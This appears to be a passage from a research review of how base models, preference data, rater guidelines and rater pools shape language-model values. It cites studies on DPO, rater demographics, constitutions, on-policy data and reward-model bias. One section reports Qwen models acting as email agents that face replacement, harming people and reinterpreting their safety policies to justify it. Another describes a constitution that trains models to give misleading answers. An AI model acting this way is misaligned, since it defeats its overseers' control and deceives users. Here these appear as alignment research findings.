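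Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training changes values only when the preferred and rejected responses differ in values. This fits their DPO results well, but not their PPO results. After training on UltraFeedback, PPO raised support for immigration by 0.11 and for climate action by 0.20, apparently in the same Llama model. On the synthetic pairs that favoured support, which have a wider value gap, the increases were 0.00 and 0.05. UltraFeedback is more than six times larger, which may partly explain its greater effect. The increase of 0.20 is also hard to reconcile with their description of such shifts as minimal.

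### Do base models dominate?

Itzhak et al. measured cognitive biases, Murthy et al. measured the weights behind polite replies, and Christian et al. measured the ranking of words. All three found a persistent effect of the starting model, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Determining whether the starting model *dominates* also requires comparing its effect with that of a particular change in the data.

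Part of the disagreement with Bhatia and colleagues comes from what counts as the base model. If instruction data determines much of a model's values, as they argue, the lasting difference between Qwen and Llama in the politeness experiment could come from the two companies' instruction data rather than from pretraining. Christian and colleagues have better evidence for pretraining's influence, since the purely pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already differed in the same direction. But this doesn't show how much of the later gap pretraining caused, because instruction tuning could have widened or narrowed it. Only Itzhak and colleagues both started from purely pretrained models and reported that the starting model mattered more than the data.

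The range of data matters at least as much. Bhatia and colleagues' results show this without any comparison across laboratories. When they trained Llama with DPO on two sets of synthetic labels, reversing the labels changed its support for abortion by 0.89, so preference data can nearly determine a model's stance. A developer who tried only UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF would conclude that preference data hardly affect it. The algorithm and the starting model are the same in both cases, and only the data differ.

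The choice of base models matters in the same way. If Christian and colleagues had trained only Llama and Gemma, their results would suggest that training on 100,000 comparisons removes much of the base model's influence. Adding Qwen changes that conclusion. Itzhak and colleagues chose OLMo and T5 partly for their contrasting biases, so their experiment is useful for tracing the source of a known difference but not for estimating how much two typical pretrained models differ.

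Even if base models and datasets are chosen without bias, the result depends heavily on chance when there are only two of each. Suppose that base models and datasets were equally influential in general, with normally distributed effects, and that an experimenter drew two of each at random and measured one value without error. One factor would then appear at least twice as influential as the other 59 percent of the time. Measuring many values helps to the extent that they vary independently, which is an advantage of having 32 biases. More seeds or test prompts would not reduce this element of chance, which comes from the selection of models and datasets.

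Whether the base model or the training data has more influence also depends on the amount of training. With no training, every difference between two models comes from their base models, and the data can only gain influence from there. Experiments that use one epoch of preference training, LoRA or a few thousand comparisons stay fairly close to that starting point. Their results are still valid, since many developers train this way, but more training could reverse which factor has more influence.

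The evidence suggests that a developer's choice between two model families deserves at least as much attention as the choice between two popular preference datasets. A developer who can write preference data with opposing stances has a much stronger tool, at least with DPO. Instruction data may also matter beyond political opinion. Bhatia and colleagues cite *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, a 2026 blog post by Engels, Conmy and others, as evidence that their findings extend to safety.

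None of these experiments provides much evidence about guidelines or raters. UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF differ in their prompts, responses and criteria for a good answer, and in whether people or AI models judged the responses, so a difference between models trained on them could come from any of these. Bhatia and colleagues' reversed labels avoid that problem, but no group of people chose them. They show how far labels can move a model when every label favours the same side, and real raters following guidelines will rarely be so unanimous.

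## Experiments that vary guidelines and rater pools

Two experiments recruited people to judge text and trained models on their judgements. One varied the task layout within a single rater pool, and the other compared social groups who all worked from the same definitions. Later experiments change the written principles but use no human raters, so they do not measure how a guideline's effect depends on the people who follow it.

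### Five versions of a labelling task

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people in the United States to label tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the task, which differed only in layout. Everyone read the same definitions and examples. Each group labelled the same 3,000 tweets, with three people per tweet.

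| Version | Layout | Labelled offensive (%) | Labelled hate speech (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both questions on one screen | 51.6 | 26.8 |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8 | 29.6 |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5 | 28.2 |
| D | Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4 | 33.5 |
| E | Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0 | 31.8 |

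Raters using version D applied the hate-speech label a quarter more often than raters using version A, a gap of 6.7 percentage points. This is unlikely to be chance, since the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between labels from the same person. The evidence for smaller gaps is weaker. Kern and colleagues report the 1.4-point gap between B and C as highly significant, but a simple comparison would put it at only about two standard errors even if every label were independent. In earlier work that they cite, reversing the order of the same two screens changed the share of hate-speech labels by 7 points, so the size of the order effect seems to vary between studies.

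They then fine-tuned BERT, an early language model used mostly for classifying text, on the labels from each version, using ten seeds. They measured how closely the classifiers' predictions agreed on 750 held-out tweets with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On offensive language, the classifiers trained on versions B to E agreed closely with one another (0.86 to 0.90) but less with those trained on version A (0.68 to 0.75). On hate speech, agreement between versions ranged from 0.75 to 0.84.

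The labels themselves agreed less. Using the three raters' most common answer for each tweet, agreement between versions on hate speech was only 0.48 to 0.60. Labels from only three raters are noisy, and training on thousands of them averages out some of the noise, so comparing labels can overstate how much the trained models will differ. It is also unclear how much of the models' remaining disagreement comes from the layout, because the experiment did not compare classifiers trained on labels from two separate groups who used the same version. Those classifiers would also disagree somewhat.

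These results do not test a guideline about values, because the definitions were the same in all five layouts. Each classifier predicted labels from the layout it was trained on no better than labels from the others, which suggests that the classifiers did not learn different ideas of hate speech. The effect of layout matters for guideline research mainly because, when a company introduces a new guideline and a new labelling form together, the form could shift label rates by several points.

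Kern and colleagues randomly assigned raters to different layouts, and the same method would work equally well with two guideline texts. Each rater used one version throughout and earned a fixed hourly wage, and the groups showed no meaningful demographic imbalance. Random assignment does not equalise the work, though. Version A took up to 50 screens and the others up to 100, and Kern and colleagues suggest that tiredness may have lowered the quality of the second batch of labels in the longer versions. A longer guideline could also tire raters, and the measured effect would then combine its content with its length.

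### Feedback from different social groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, varied the raters but gave them all the same definitions, in English or German. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender in five ways, including for toxicity and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings in all. To get responses that differed in values, the researchers had an uncensored 7-billion-parameter model answer under several instructions, such as to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy or as an empathetic person.

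The groups rated differently, though by less than the headline figures suggest. Men rated responses "18% less toxic" than women did, but this describes an odds ratio of 0.82. Where a woman has an even chance of giving at least a certain toxicity rating, a man has a chance of about 45 percent. For emotional awareness, the odds ratio is 1.27 for conservatives compared with liberals and 1.44 for Black compared with White participants, which would turn an even chance into 56 and 59 percent. (The 27.9 percent that the abstract gives for conservatives belongs to a different rating, sensitivity.)

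The researchers then used DPO to train seven models separately on each group's ratings, with the same number of ratings from each group. The models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters and were already instruction-tuned or otherwise adapted. GPT-4o-mini scored the responses for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and judged whether each one was emotionally aware. Separate experiments varied the rating scale, the treatment of disagreement and the algorithm. The table gives differences between averages over the seven models.

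| What changed | Comparison | Toxicity | Emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Women instead of men | −0.035 | |
| Raters | Liberals instead of conservatives | | +0.049 |
| Raters | White instead of Black | | +0.046 |
| Scale | Five points instead of two | −0.044 | |
| Disagreement | Keep all ratings instead of averaging | −0.013 | |
| Disagreement | Keep all ratings instead of majority vote | −0.084 | |
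| Disagreement | Keep all ratings instead of unanimous cases only | −0.203 | |
| Algorithm | DPO instead of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method | −0.139 | +0.055 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that technical choices have stronger effects than the raters' demographics, but this depends on which choices are compared. Moving from majority voting to keeping all ratings lowers toxicity more than replacing men with women, but moving from averaging to keeping all ratings lowers it less. Some of the largest differences may also reflect the amount of training data. Raters disagreed on about 85 percent of responses, so training only on unanimous cases discards most of the dataset. The amount of data explains the majority-voting result less well, because averaging also leaves one label per response and does nearly as well as keeping all ratings.

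Conservative and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. These results are compatible because DPO learns only from comparisons between responses, so rating every response one step higher doesn't change what the model learns. The scores also depend on how GPT-4o-mini judges emotional awareness, which may be closer to one group's view than another's. Two human experts agreed with its scores 85 percent of the time, but on only 50 responses.

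Agreement on toxicity was the same among men as among women (an alpha of 0.38 in each group), so the difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to one group rating more consistently and therefore having a stronger effect on the model.

Every group comparison used the same technical design (the five-point scale, all ratings and DPO), so nobody knows whether the gap between models trained on women's and men's ratings would remain under majority voting. The experiments crossed rater group with base model by training all seven models on each group's ratings. Ali and colleagues treat the seven as replications and report the pooled effect, which they describe as consistent across models.

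All seven models in this replication learned from the same set of ratings. The comparison by ethnicity rests on at most 138 Black participants, or 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Its p-value of 0.001 therefore indicates that another model trained on these ratings would probably show the effect, but not that ratings from another 138 people would produce it. The study reports no second sample of raters from any group and no repeated training runs with new seeds.

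The researchers removed about a quarter of recruits for failing attention checks or finishing in under five minutes. In a comparison of guidelines, a minimum time like this would undo the random assignment, because it would exclude fewer raters whose guideline took longer to read.

### Changing the written principles

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) held the fine-tuning data fixed and changed the model specification that explains it. They wrote two specifications that account for the same tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One gives affordability as the reason, and the other gives a preference for American culture. They trained copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on synthetic documents about one specification or the other, then fine-tuned the copies on identical conversations about cheese.

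The first model went on to prefer cheaper items in areas such as art and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American political positions. The experiment used four seeds. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations learned the intended value less well, so the effect of the documents depended on the later conversations.

The cheese experiment is a clean comparison of two texts, but the model received them directly, without raters who might misread them, ignore them or already agree with them. It therefore shows that written reasons can change what a model learns from the same examples, but not what raters would do with those reasons.

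A second experiment by Li and colleagues is closer to a choice that developers face. They wrote three specifications with the same five rules. One had only the rules, one added the reasons behind them, and one added detailed subrules until it was as long as the version with reasons. They also kept the amount of training data equal, so any difference in results between the two longer versions comes from their content rather than their length. A study of human raters could use the same controls.

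They tested two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters as email agents that discover they may be replaced and have an opportunity to do harm. Both longer specifications reduced harmful behaviour. The researchers also measured how often a model reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify a harmful action:

| Specification | Qwen2.5-32B (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20 | 6 |
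| Rules and subrules | 12 | 2 |
| Rules and reasons | 2 | 0 |

Adding reasons lowers the rate by 18 points in one model and by 6 in Qwen3. This difference may not reflect an interaction between specification and base model, because Qwen3's rate could not have fallen by more than 6 points. It is safer to conclude that the three specifications rank in the same order in both models.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote 11 "constitutions", each a list of about ten first-person statements describing a character, such as loving, sarcastic or deliberately misaligned. They applied each constitution to instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. For each prompt, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, was given the constitution and wrote the preferred response, while the model in training wrote the rejected response without seeing the constitution.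 After DPO on these pairs, each model also trained on its own written reflections and conversations with itself.

To measure the results, the researchers gave a model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. GLM 4.5 Air then judged which trait the response showed. Repeating this many times produced a ranking of about 150 traits for each model. The average correlation between the three base models' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution.

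The differences between base models thus shrank a great deal, whereas they largely persisted in the experiments with ordinary preference data. The constitution may not be the only cause, because all three models learned to imitate GLM 4.5 Air and may have come to share its general manner. Training them on its responses without any constitution would show how much this imitation contributed. GLM 4.5 Air also judged the traits, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity.

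Their capability tests give rough evidence of how the constitution and base model interact. The misaligned constitution calls for plausible but misleading information, so a model that adopts that character should lose accuracy on ARC Challenge, a science test.

| Constitution | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B (%) | Gemma 3 4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Loving | 58.4 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
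| Misaligned | 41.9 | 52.7 | 49.3 |

The three models start with about the same accuracy on science questions. Switching from the loving to the misaligned constitution lowers Llama's accuracy by 16.5 points, but Qwen's and Gemma's by only about 8. The difference between Llama's and Qwen's drops is about three times the standard error due to the limited number of test questions. This error doesn't include variation between training runs, and accuracy is an indirect measure of a value. Even so, the result is some evidence that the same text can have twice the effect in one base model as in another.

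These comparisons do not completely isolate the effect of the constitution's text. Some of the prompts were specific to each constitution, so changing the constitution also changed what the training conversations were about. The rejected responses also differed between base models, because each model wrote its own.

### AI feedback as a substitute for a rater pool

In this experiment, GLM 4.5 Air turned a written text into preferences, as raters do in an ordinary pipeline. In Constitutional AI, the method the experiment builds on, a model similarly critiques or compares responses according to written principles, and developers train on the result. The $r$ in $V(b,g,r)$ is then a judging model instead of a population of people.

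Using a model as the rater makes guidelines much easier to compare because a model, unlike a human, can apply guideline 2 with no memory of guideline 1. The same model can therefore label every pair under both guidelines, so none of the difference in labels can come from differences between groups of raters.

The drawback of using one model as the judge is that all the judgements reflect that model's view, however many it makes. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports that several leading models disagreed when judging whether responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, largely because they interpreted its principles differently. Choosing a judge is thus like choosing a rater pool, and an experiment that uses only one judge cannot separate the effect of the guideline from the effect of that judge's interpretation.

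The choice of judge should matter most where the guidelines leave the most room for interpretation. Anthropic argues that when a specification gives no clear guidance on conflicts between its principles, the training signal from methods such as Constitutional AI often becomes mixed. Human raters have the same kind of discretion, but crossing guidelines with model judges is far cheaper than crossing them with rater populations, because a developer pays only for computing time to run five models on the same pairs.

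A more serious problem arises when a model judges or critiques its own responses, because replacing base model A with B also replaces the judge. The experiment then includes A judged by A and B judged by B but neither mixed case, so the effects of base model and rater can't be separated. Using the same outside judge for every base model avoids this. Maiya and colleagues did so in the DPO stage, but not in the later stage, when the models trained on their own reflections.

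AI feedback may also make a guideline's effect look stronger than it would be with human raters. In the pairs built by Maiya and colleagues, the response written under the constitution is always the preferred one. People applying the same constitution would sometimes disagree or misapply it, so the model would receive a weaker training signal. A guideline that has the same effect with five judging models might still have different effects with raters from two countries, for instance because people in one of them find its rule objectionable.

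### The missing combination

Each of these experiments leaves out a different part of the three-way design.

| Experiment | Guidelines or principles | Raters | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kern and colleagues | Five layouts, one set of definitions | One pool | BERT |
| Ali and colleagues | One set of definitions | Three pairs of social groups | Seven |
| Maiya and colleagues | Eleven constitutions | One AI model | Three |
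| Li and colleagues, second experiment | Three specifications | None | Two |

Some of the experiments listed here cross base models with groups of raters, and others cross them with written principles, but none varies both the principles and the raters. A brief, non-exhaustive search found no published experiment that crosses guideline version with rater pool and then trains models on the results, though one may exist. It therefore also found no experiment that fully crosses both factors with several base models.

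Comparing two separate studies does not fill the gap if they differ in both base model and guideline. In the invented table, switching from pool X to pool Y raises the score with base model B by 16 points under guideline 1 and 6 points under guideline 2. With base model A, the increases are 4 and 0. Suppose one laboratory tests only base model B with guideline 1 and finds the 16-point effect, while another tests only base model A with guideline 2 and finds no effect. It would be wrong to attribute the whole difference to the guideline, since much of it comes from the base models. The two studies cannot show this, even together, because neither tests base model B with guideline 2 or base model A with guideline 1.

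Suppose two studies use the same base model, but one measures the guideline's effect with pool X and the other measures the pool's effect under guideline 1. Together they cover only three of the four combinations of guideline and pool needed to calculate the interaction.

Real studies also differ in what they measure. Kern and colleagues measured label predictions for tweets, while Ali and colleagues measured the toxicity and emotional awareness of chatbot responses, so their effects cannot be expressed on one scale. Published descriptions often omit the details needed to judge whether two rater pools are alike. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine 2,667 annotation tasks in papers from 2018 to 2025. They found that papers frequently left out the raters' training, language proficiency, pay and social background.

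Existing data could supply some of the missing evidence. Kern and colleagues published every label along with the annotator's version of the task and demographic details. A researcher could split each version's annotators evenly by one of these characteristics, which would give ten groups of about 90 people, and train a classifier on each group's labels. Comparing the classifiers would show whether the effect of task layout depends on who is labelling, but it would not show whether the effect of a value guideline also depends on this.

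If we again assume a correlation of 0.1, a new experiment could use two groups of 180 raters, with each rater labelling 50 items, to estimate a guideline's effect on label rates with a standard error of about 1.6 points. To estimate with the same precision how much that effect differs between two rater pools, it would need four groups of 360, or 1,440 people. That is about a third more than Ali and colleagues recruited, although each person would label ten times as many items.

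## Holding the rated responses fixed

An experiment that crosses guidelines with rater pools can include several base models without extra raters if every base model is trained on the same rated responses. These responses are off-policy, meaning that they come from a source other than the model being trained. The design keeps rating costs low and makes labels easy to compare, but its results hold only for the responses the developer chose.

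### The design step by step

1. Choose the prompts and generate the responses once, using models that are not among the base models under study.
2. Check that the responses differ in the value of interest, replace comparisons in which they don't, and then freeze the set.
3. Within each rater pool, assign people at random to one guideline version. Every group rates the same comparisons.
4. Save one preference dataset for each combination of guideline and pool. The datasets contain the same text and differ only in which responses count as preferred.
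5. Train every base model on every dataset and evaluate all the models in the same way.

If each base model writes its own responses (the on-policy design), an experiment with three base models, two guidelines and three rater pools requires raters to label 18 datasets. If the responses are fixed, they label only six, one for each combination of guideline and pool. At 10,000 comparisons per dataset, that is 60,000 judgements instead of 180,000. A fourth base model would add 60,000 judgements to the on-policy design and none to the fixed one.

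The saving makes the comparison between pools less precise. If different people rate each dataset, the on-policy design has six samples of raters from each pool and the fixed design has two, so chance differences between samples contribute three times as much variance in the fixed design. Dividing each dataset among three times as many raters removes most of this disadvantage.

In this design the base model does not affect what raters see, so the difference between two base models trained on the same dataset is a controlled direct effect, like the gap Christian and colleagues measured between reward models built from Llama and Gemma.

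### Comparing labels before training

Because every group rates the same comparisons, a developer can learn a good deal before training anything. Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons, and the majority in pool X picks the response that favours personal choice in 60 percent of them, against 66 percent in pool Y. If the two pools had rated different comparisons, the standard error of this six-point difference would be about 2.2 points. With the same comparisons, only those on which the pools disagree matter. If pool Y switches to the personal-choice response in 10 percent of comparisons and away from it in 4 percent, the standard error falls to 1.2 points. (Neither figure includes the chance involved in recruiting the raters.)

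The developer can also read the 14 percent of comparisons on which the pools disagree and see whether they concern careers, ageing parents or just the length of the response. The other 86 percent give both models the same training signal, if each comparison has a single majority label. If two pools or two guidelines produce almost identical labels, training separate models is of little use, because any difference between the models would come mostly from the random seeds.

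### One set of responses, one answer

In the invented example, base models A and B score 24 and 56 when pool Y rates each model's own responses, but 30 and 35 when pool Y rates off-the-shelf responses. Suppose they score 27 and 33 when pool X rates the off-the-shelf responses. Switching from pool X to pool Y then adds 3 points for A and 2 for B, compared with 4 and 16 when the pools rate each model's own responses.

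Fixing the responses removes one cause of interactions between base models and raters. A developer who ran only the fixed design would conclude that the choice of raters hardly matters and that its effect barely depends on the base model. That conclusion would be true of the off-the-shelf responses but badly wrong for a pipeline in which B writes its own responses.

How much this matters depends on the pipeline. If a developer always trains on an existing collection of responses, the responses are already fixed, so the fixed design measures the effect the developer needs to know.

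### When responses leave nothing to disagree about

Fixed responses can also hide a real difference between rater pools. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and picked a favourite from four responses to each. The researchers had hand-picked three of the responses, usually one from each end of a value dimension and one in between. The fourth was an ordinary response from Llama 3.3 70B.

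Most of the prompts concerned one of two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. People within each country varied widely on both. When 21 leading models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all scored as secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41 percent of people had preference scores at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions.

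The 41 percent probably understates how many people are content with what models write. Americans picked the ordinary Llama response 61 percent of the time and Indians 35 percent, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices from the main analysis because the ordinary response usually duplicated one end of a dimension. When they included the choices, the scores shifted toward self-expression, but a significant part of each country's population still leaned toward survival values.

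The lack of variety among models limits what raters can express. When a model wrote four responses to a prompt independently, at least one expressed traditional values for an average of only 15 percent of prompts across models, and at least one expressed survival values for 30 percent. The researchers then asked a single model to write all four responses together so that they would "represent diverse values". The figures rose to 60 and 53 percent, although the instruction named neither kind of value.

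Suppose rater pool X picks a traditional response 30 percent of the time when one is available, and pool Y picks it 70 percent of the time. If only 15 percent of prompts offer one, the overall difference between the pools is 0.15 × 40 = 6 percentage points. If 60 percent do, the difference is 24 points. Detecting a difference a quarter as large takes roughly 16 times as many comparisons, so an experiment with ordinary responses could easily make two very different pools look alike.

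Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models could learn values from such data. They took prompts from PRISM, a preference dataset with many value-laden conversations, and prepared three sets of responses. Llama 3.3 70B wrote one set independently and another after being told to make the responses diverse. The third set was PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 earlier models. A GPT-4o judge labelled each set four times, favouring a different one of the four values each time. The researchers used four methods to adapt instruction-tuned Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and measured how often the same judge found that the adapted model expressed the chosen value more strongly than the original did.

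The table averages these win rates over both models and all four values. A rate of 50 percent means no change.

| Method | One model, independent (%) | 21 models, independent (%) | One model, diverse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples in the prompt | 50 | 52 | 60 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51 | 55 | 69 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 55 | 58 | 81 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 53 | 56 | 75 |

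Diverse responses from one model beat ordinary responses from 21 models by a wide margin. They gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of method, model and value. The exception was the attempt to steer the 8-billion-parameter model toward survival values with examples in the prompt, where their win rate was only 43 percent. The GRPO comparison is less controlled than the others because many runs on ordinary responses used a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, which the researchers needed to stop the models from collapsing into refusals. The DPO settings didn't vary in this way.

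A likely reason for the poor results with ordinary responses is that when several responses tied, the researchers arbitrarily labelled one as preferred, so many labels were meaningless. A judge who cares only about tradition, human or not, has no basis for choosing among four equally secular responses. The experiment used no human raters, and every label in a dataset favoured the same value, so it shows what a model can learn from a set of responses rather than what any real group of raters would teach it.

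Letting the base model write the responses does not solve this problem. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the ordinary responses in the single-model set, and training it on them with DPO gave an average win rate of 54 percent, compared with 79 percent when it was trained on its diverse responses. If an on-policy experiment finds that two rater pools lead to the same model, the finding may be correct for that pipeline and still provide little evidence about whether the raters share the same values.

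Diverse responses do not guarantee a difference between rater pools either. The survey offered people clear alternatives, yet preferences were distributed similarly across the five countries and varied mostly within each one. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the prompts were everyday and non-political. Two national rater pools might therefore label responses to such prompts similarly. An experimenter who wants to know whether raters' values matter could use more contentious prompts, or define the pools by their members' values instead of their nationality.

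Anyone planning a fixed design can use Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected with their diverse method. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people rated the same responses, which allows a direct comparison of rater pools, though not of guideline versions.

### Responses the model would not have written

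Preference training on fixed responses may also have less effect on a model's own writing. DPO changes the relative probability of two given texts. If the model would rarely write either one, this may have little effect on the responses it does write.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) compared offline training, on a fixed set of responses, with online training, in which the model generates new responses as it learns. They used the same loss function for both and compared models that had drifted equally far from their starting point. Online training generally gave better responses on all four datasets. Neither the variety nor the quality of the fixed responses convincingly explained the gap, but offline training improved when the fixed responses came from something close to the starting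 model.

They also found that offline training made models better at telling preferred responses from rejected ones, but worse at writing good ones. Measuring values with multiple-choice questions could therefore overstate the raters' effect on a model's behaviour, because a model trained on fixed responses might recognise the answers that pool Y prefers and still rarely write them.

More recent work suggests that the better source of responses depends on the starting model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO, either on responses from the public UltraFeedback dataset or on the model's own responses to the same prompts. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled both sets of responses. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general response quality.

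| Starting model | Before DPO (%) | After UltraFeedback responses (%) | After own responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr 7B, supervised fine-tuning only | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2, 2.7B | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Llama leads Zephyr by 7 points when both learn from UltraFeedback's responses and by 20 when each learns from its own (on-policy) responses. An experimenter with only the fixed responses would estimate about a third of the on-policy gap. The scores measure quality rather than values, but the invented example has the same kind of discrepancy.

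Sun and colleagues suggest that models go through two stages, gaining most from varied responses at first and from high-quality responses later. Zephyr fits this account. After a round of training on UltraFeedback, a second round on its own responses added 12.5 points, while another round on UltraFeedback added only 3. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a similar pattern. A lightly tuned Mistral model did better with responses from a much stronger model than with its own, whereas instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 did better with their own.

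The mismatch may matter less for values. According to *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), on-policy responses help mostly on tasks with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, and make little difference on open-ended ones. Many questions about values are open-ended, but so are many AlpacaEval requests, on which Sun and colleagues found large differences. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) cites evidence that a mismatch harms DPO more than PPO, but also that relying too heavily on a model's own responses can make training unstable. It treats the question of when on-policy data help as unsettled.

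In a factorial experiment, the main danger is that the fixed responses suit one base model better than another. If Zephyr learns more from them than Llama does, switching raters or guidelines will tend to affect Zephyr more. The developer might then conclude that Zephyr's values are easier to change, even though another set of responses would have given the opposite result. Reporting the probability that each base model assigns to the fixed responses before training would at least show how unequally they suit the models.

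### Reward models that favour their own family

The base model can still influence the result through the reward model. In an appendix to *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) examined whether reward models give higher scores to text from the models they were built on. They gave reward models based on Tulu, Llama and Qwen the same set of responses, which eight language models had written to 977 prompts, and ranked the scores for each prompt. Reward models ranked responses from their own family slightly higher than other reward models did. The difference was statistically significant, and better writing by one family cannot explain it because every reward model scored the same text.

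Malik and colleagues also found the tendency when they looked separately at reward models trained on each of two preference datasets, so giving every base model the same data does not remove it. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data also ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models trained on the other dataset did. Tulu's data include responses generated by Tulu, which is a good reason to generate the fixed responses with models outside the experiment.

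PPO creates a problem if the developer builds separate reward models from Llama and Qwen, because replacing Llama with Qwen then also replaces the scorer. This does not affect the human labels.

Using one reward model for every base model may suit some of them poorly. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B with PPO, starting from its supervised fine-tuned version, which averaged 54.1 on nine capability tests. With nine reasonably good reward models built from Tulu, the average rose to between 59.5 and 60.7. With three built from instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, it reached only 54.5 to 56.4, although these three scored higher on the reward-model benchmark and Tulu 3 and the instruction-tuned Llama share the same pretrained model. The experiment trained only one language model and measured capability, but a poorly matched reward model could well make a base model look unresponsive to raters.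 DPO avoids this problem because it doesn't use a separate reward model.

The evidence is less consistent for language models that act as judges, which matters if a developer uses one instead of a rater pool. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that 8 of 20 models favoured their own responses, 9 were biased against them and 3 showed almost no bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference among judges for their own output, though it cites another experiment in which judges favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that judges were modestly more lenient toward their own family after allowing for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's responses. A developer who relies on an AI judge should measure its bias, because the size and direction are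 both unpredictable.

### Comparing the remedies

Drawing the fixed responses in equal numbers from several outside model families keeps one family's style from dominating, but it does not ensure a range of values, as the weak results with PRISM's 21 models show. Both responses to a prompt should also come from the same model. If one comes from Mistral and the other from GPT-4o, raters may choose between writing styles instead of values. Malik and colleagues used same-model pairs in one part of their benchmark to keep general quality from affecting the comparison.

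Deliberately diverse responses are the best way to find out whether two rater pools' preferences differ at all, but they may exaggerate how much the choice of pool matters in practice. In the example of traditional responses, the difference between pools was 24 points with diverse responses and 6 with ordinary ones. A developer who ships models trained on ordinary responses will get a difference closer to 6 points.

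The developer could also make the source of the responses a fourth factor. For instance, raters could label both an ordinary and a diverse set, which would show how much the effect of the rater pool depends on coverage. More ambitiously, the developer could collect responses from each of the three base models and train every base model on each set. This takes 18 datasets, the same as ordinary on-policy collection, so the only extra expense is computing. It yields the total effect of each base model and the controlled direct effect for each set of responses. The analysis can include a term for whether a base model is learning from its own family's responses, as the regression in *CAREBench* does for judges.

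A check that requires less labelling is to run a small on-policy experiment alongside the fixed one. Each of the three base models writes its own responses, and two of the rater pools label them under one guideline, which adds six datasets.

| Design (3 base models, 2 guidelines, 3 rater pools) | Labelled datasets | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed responses, balanced or diverse | 6 | 18 |
| On-policy responses | 18 | 18 |
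| Fixed responses with a small on-policy arm | 12 | 24 |
| Ordinary and diverse fixed responses | 12 | 36 |
| Every base model trained on all three models' responses | 18 | 54 |

For most developers, the fixed design with an on-policy arm is the best value. The fixed part covers all the combinations cheaply, and the on-policy part tests whether switching raters has a similar effect when each base model writes its own responses. If the effect is similar for all three base models, the fixed results probably apply to the real pipeline, at least for that guideline and those two pools. If it differs, the developer should base decisions about raters on the on-policy results and extend that arm to the other combinations that matter.

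## Dividing a joint effect with Shapley values and interaction terms

The scores of all eight models don't by themselves determine how much of a joint change to attribute to each factor. In the invented table, a developer might want to divide the 26-point difference between A1X and B2Y among the base model, the guideline and the rater pool, perhaps to credit the teams behind them. The best-known rule for doing this is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing what a group of players earns together.

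### Switches as players

In cooperative game theory, a game consists of a set of players and a number for every coalition, meaning any subset of the players. The number is the coalition's worth. Here the players are the three switches, and a coalition $S$ is the set of switches the developer has made. Its worth is the score of the model retrained with those switches, counted from the reference combination:

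$$v(S) = V(S) - V(\varnothing).$$

$V(\varnothing)$ is A1X's score of 20. Switching the base model and the pool gives B1Y, which scores 56, so that coalition adds 56 − 20 = 36 points.

Researchers already use games of this kind to explain other changes. In *Why did the distribution change?* (2021), each player is the replacement of an old causal mechanism by a new one. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) divides a change in a model's performance among the ways its data have shifted.

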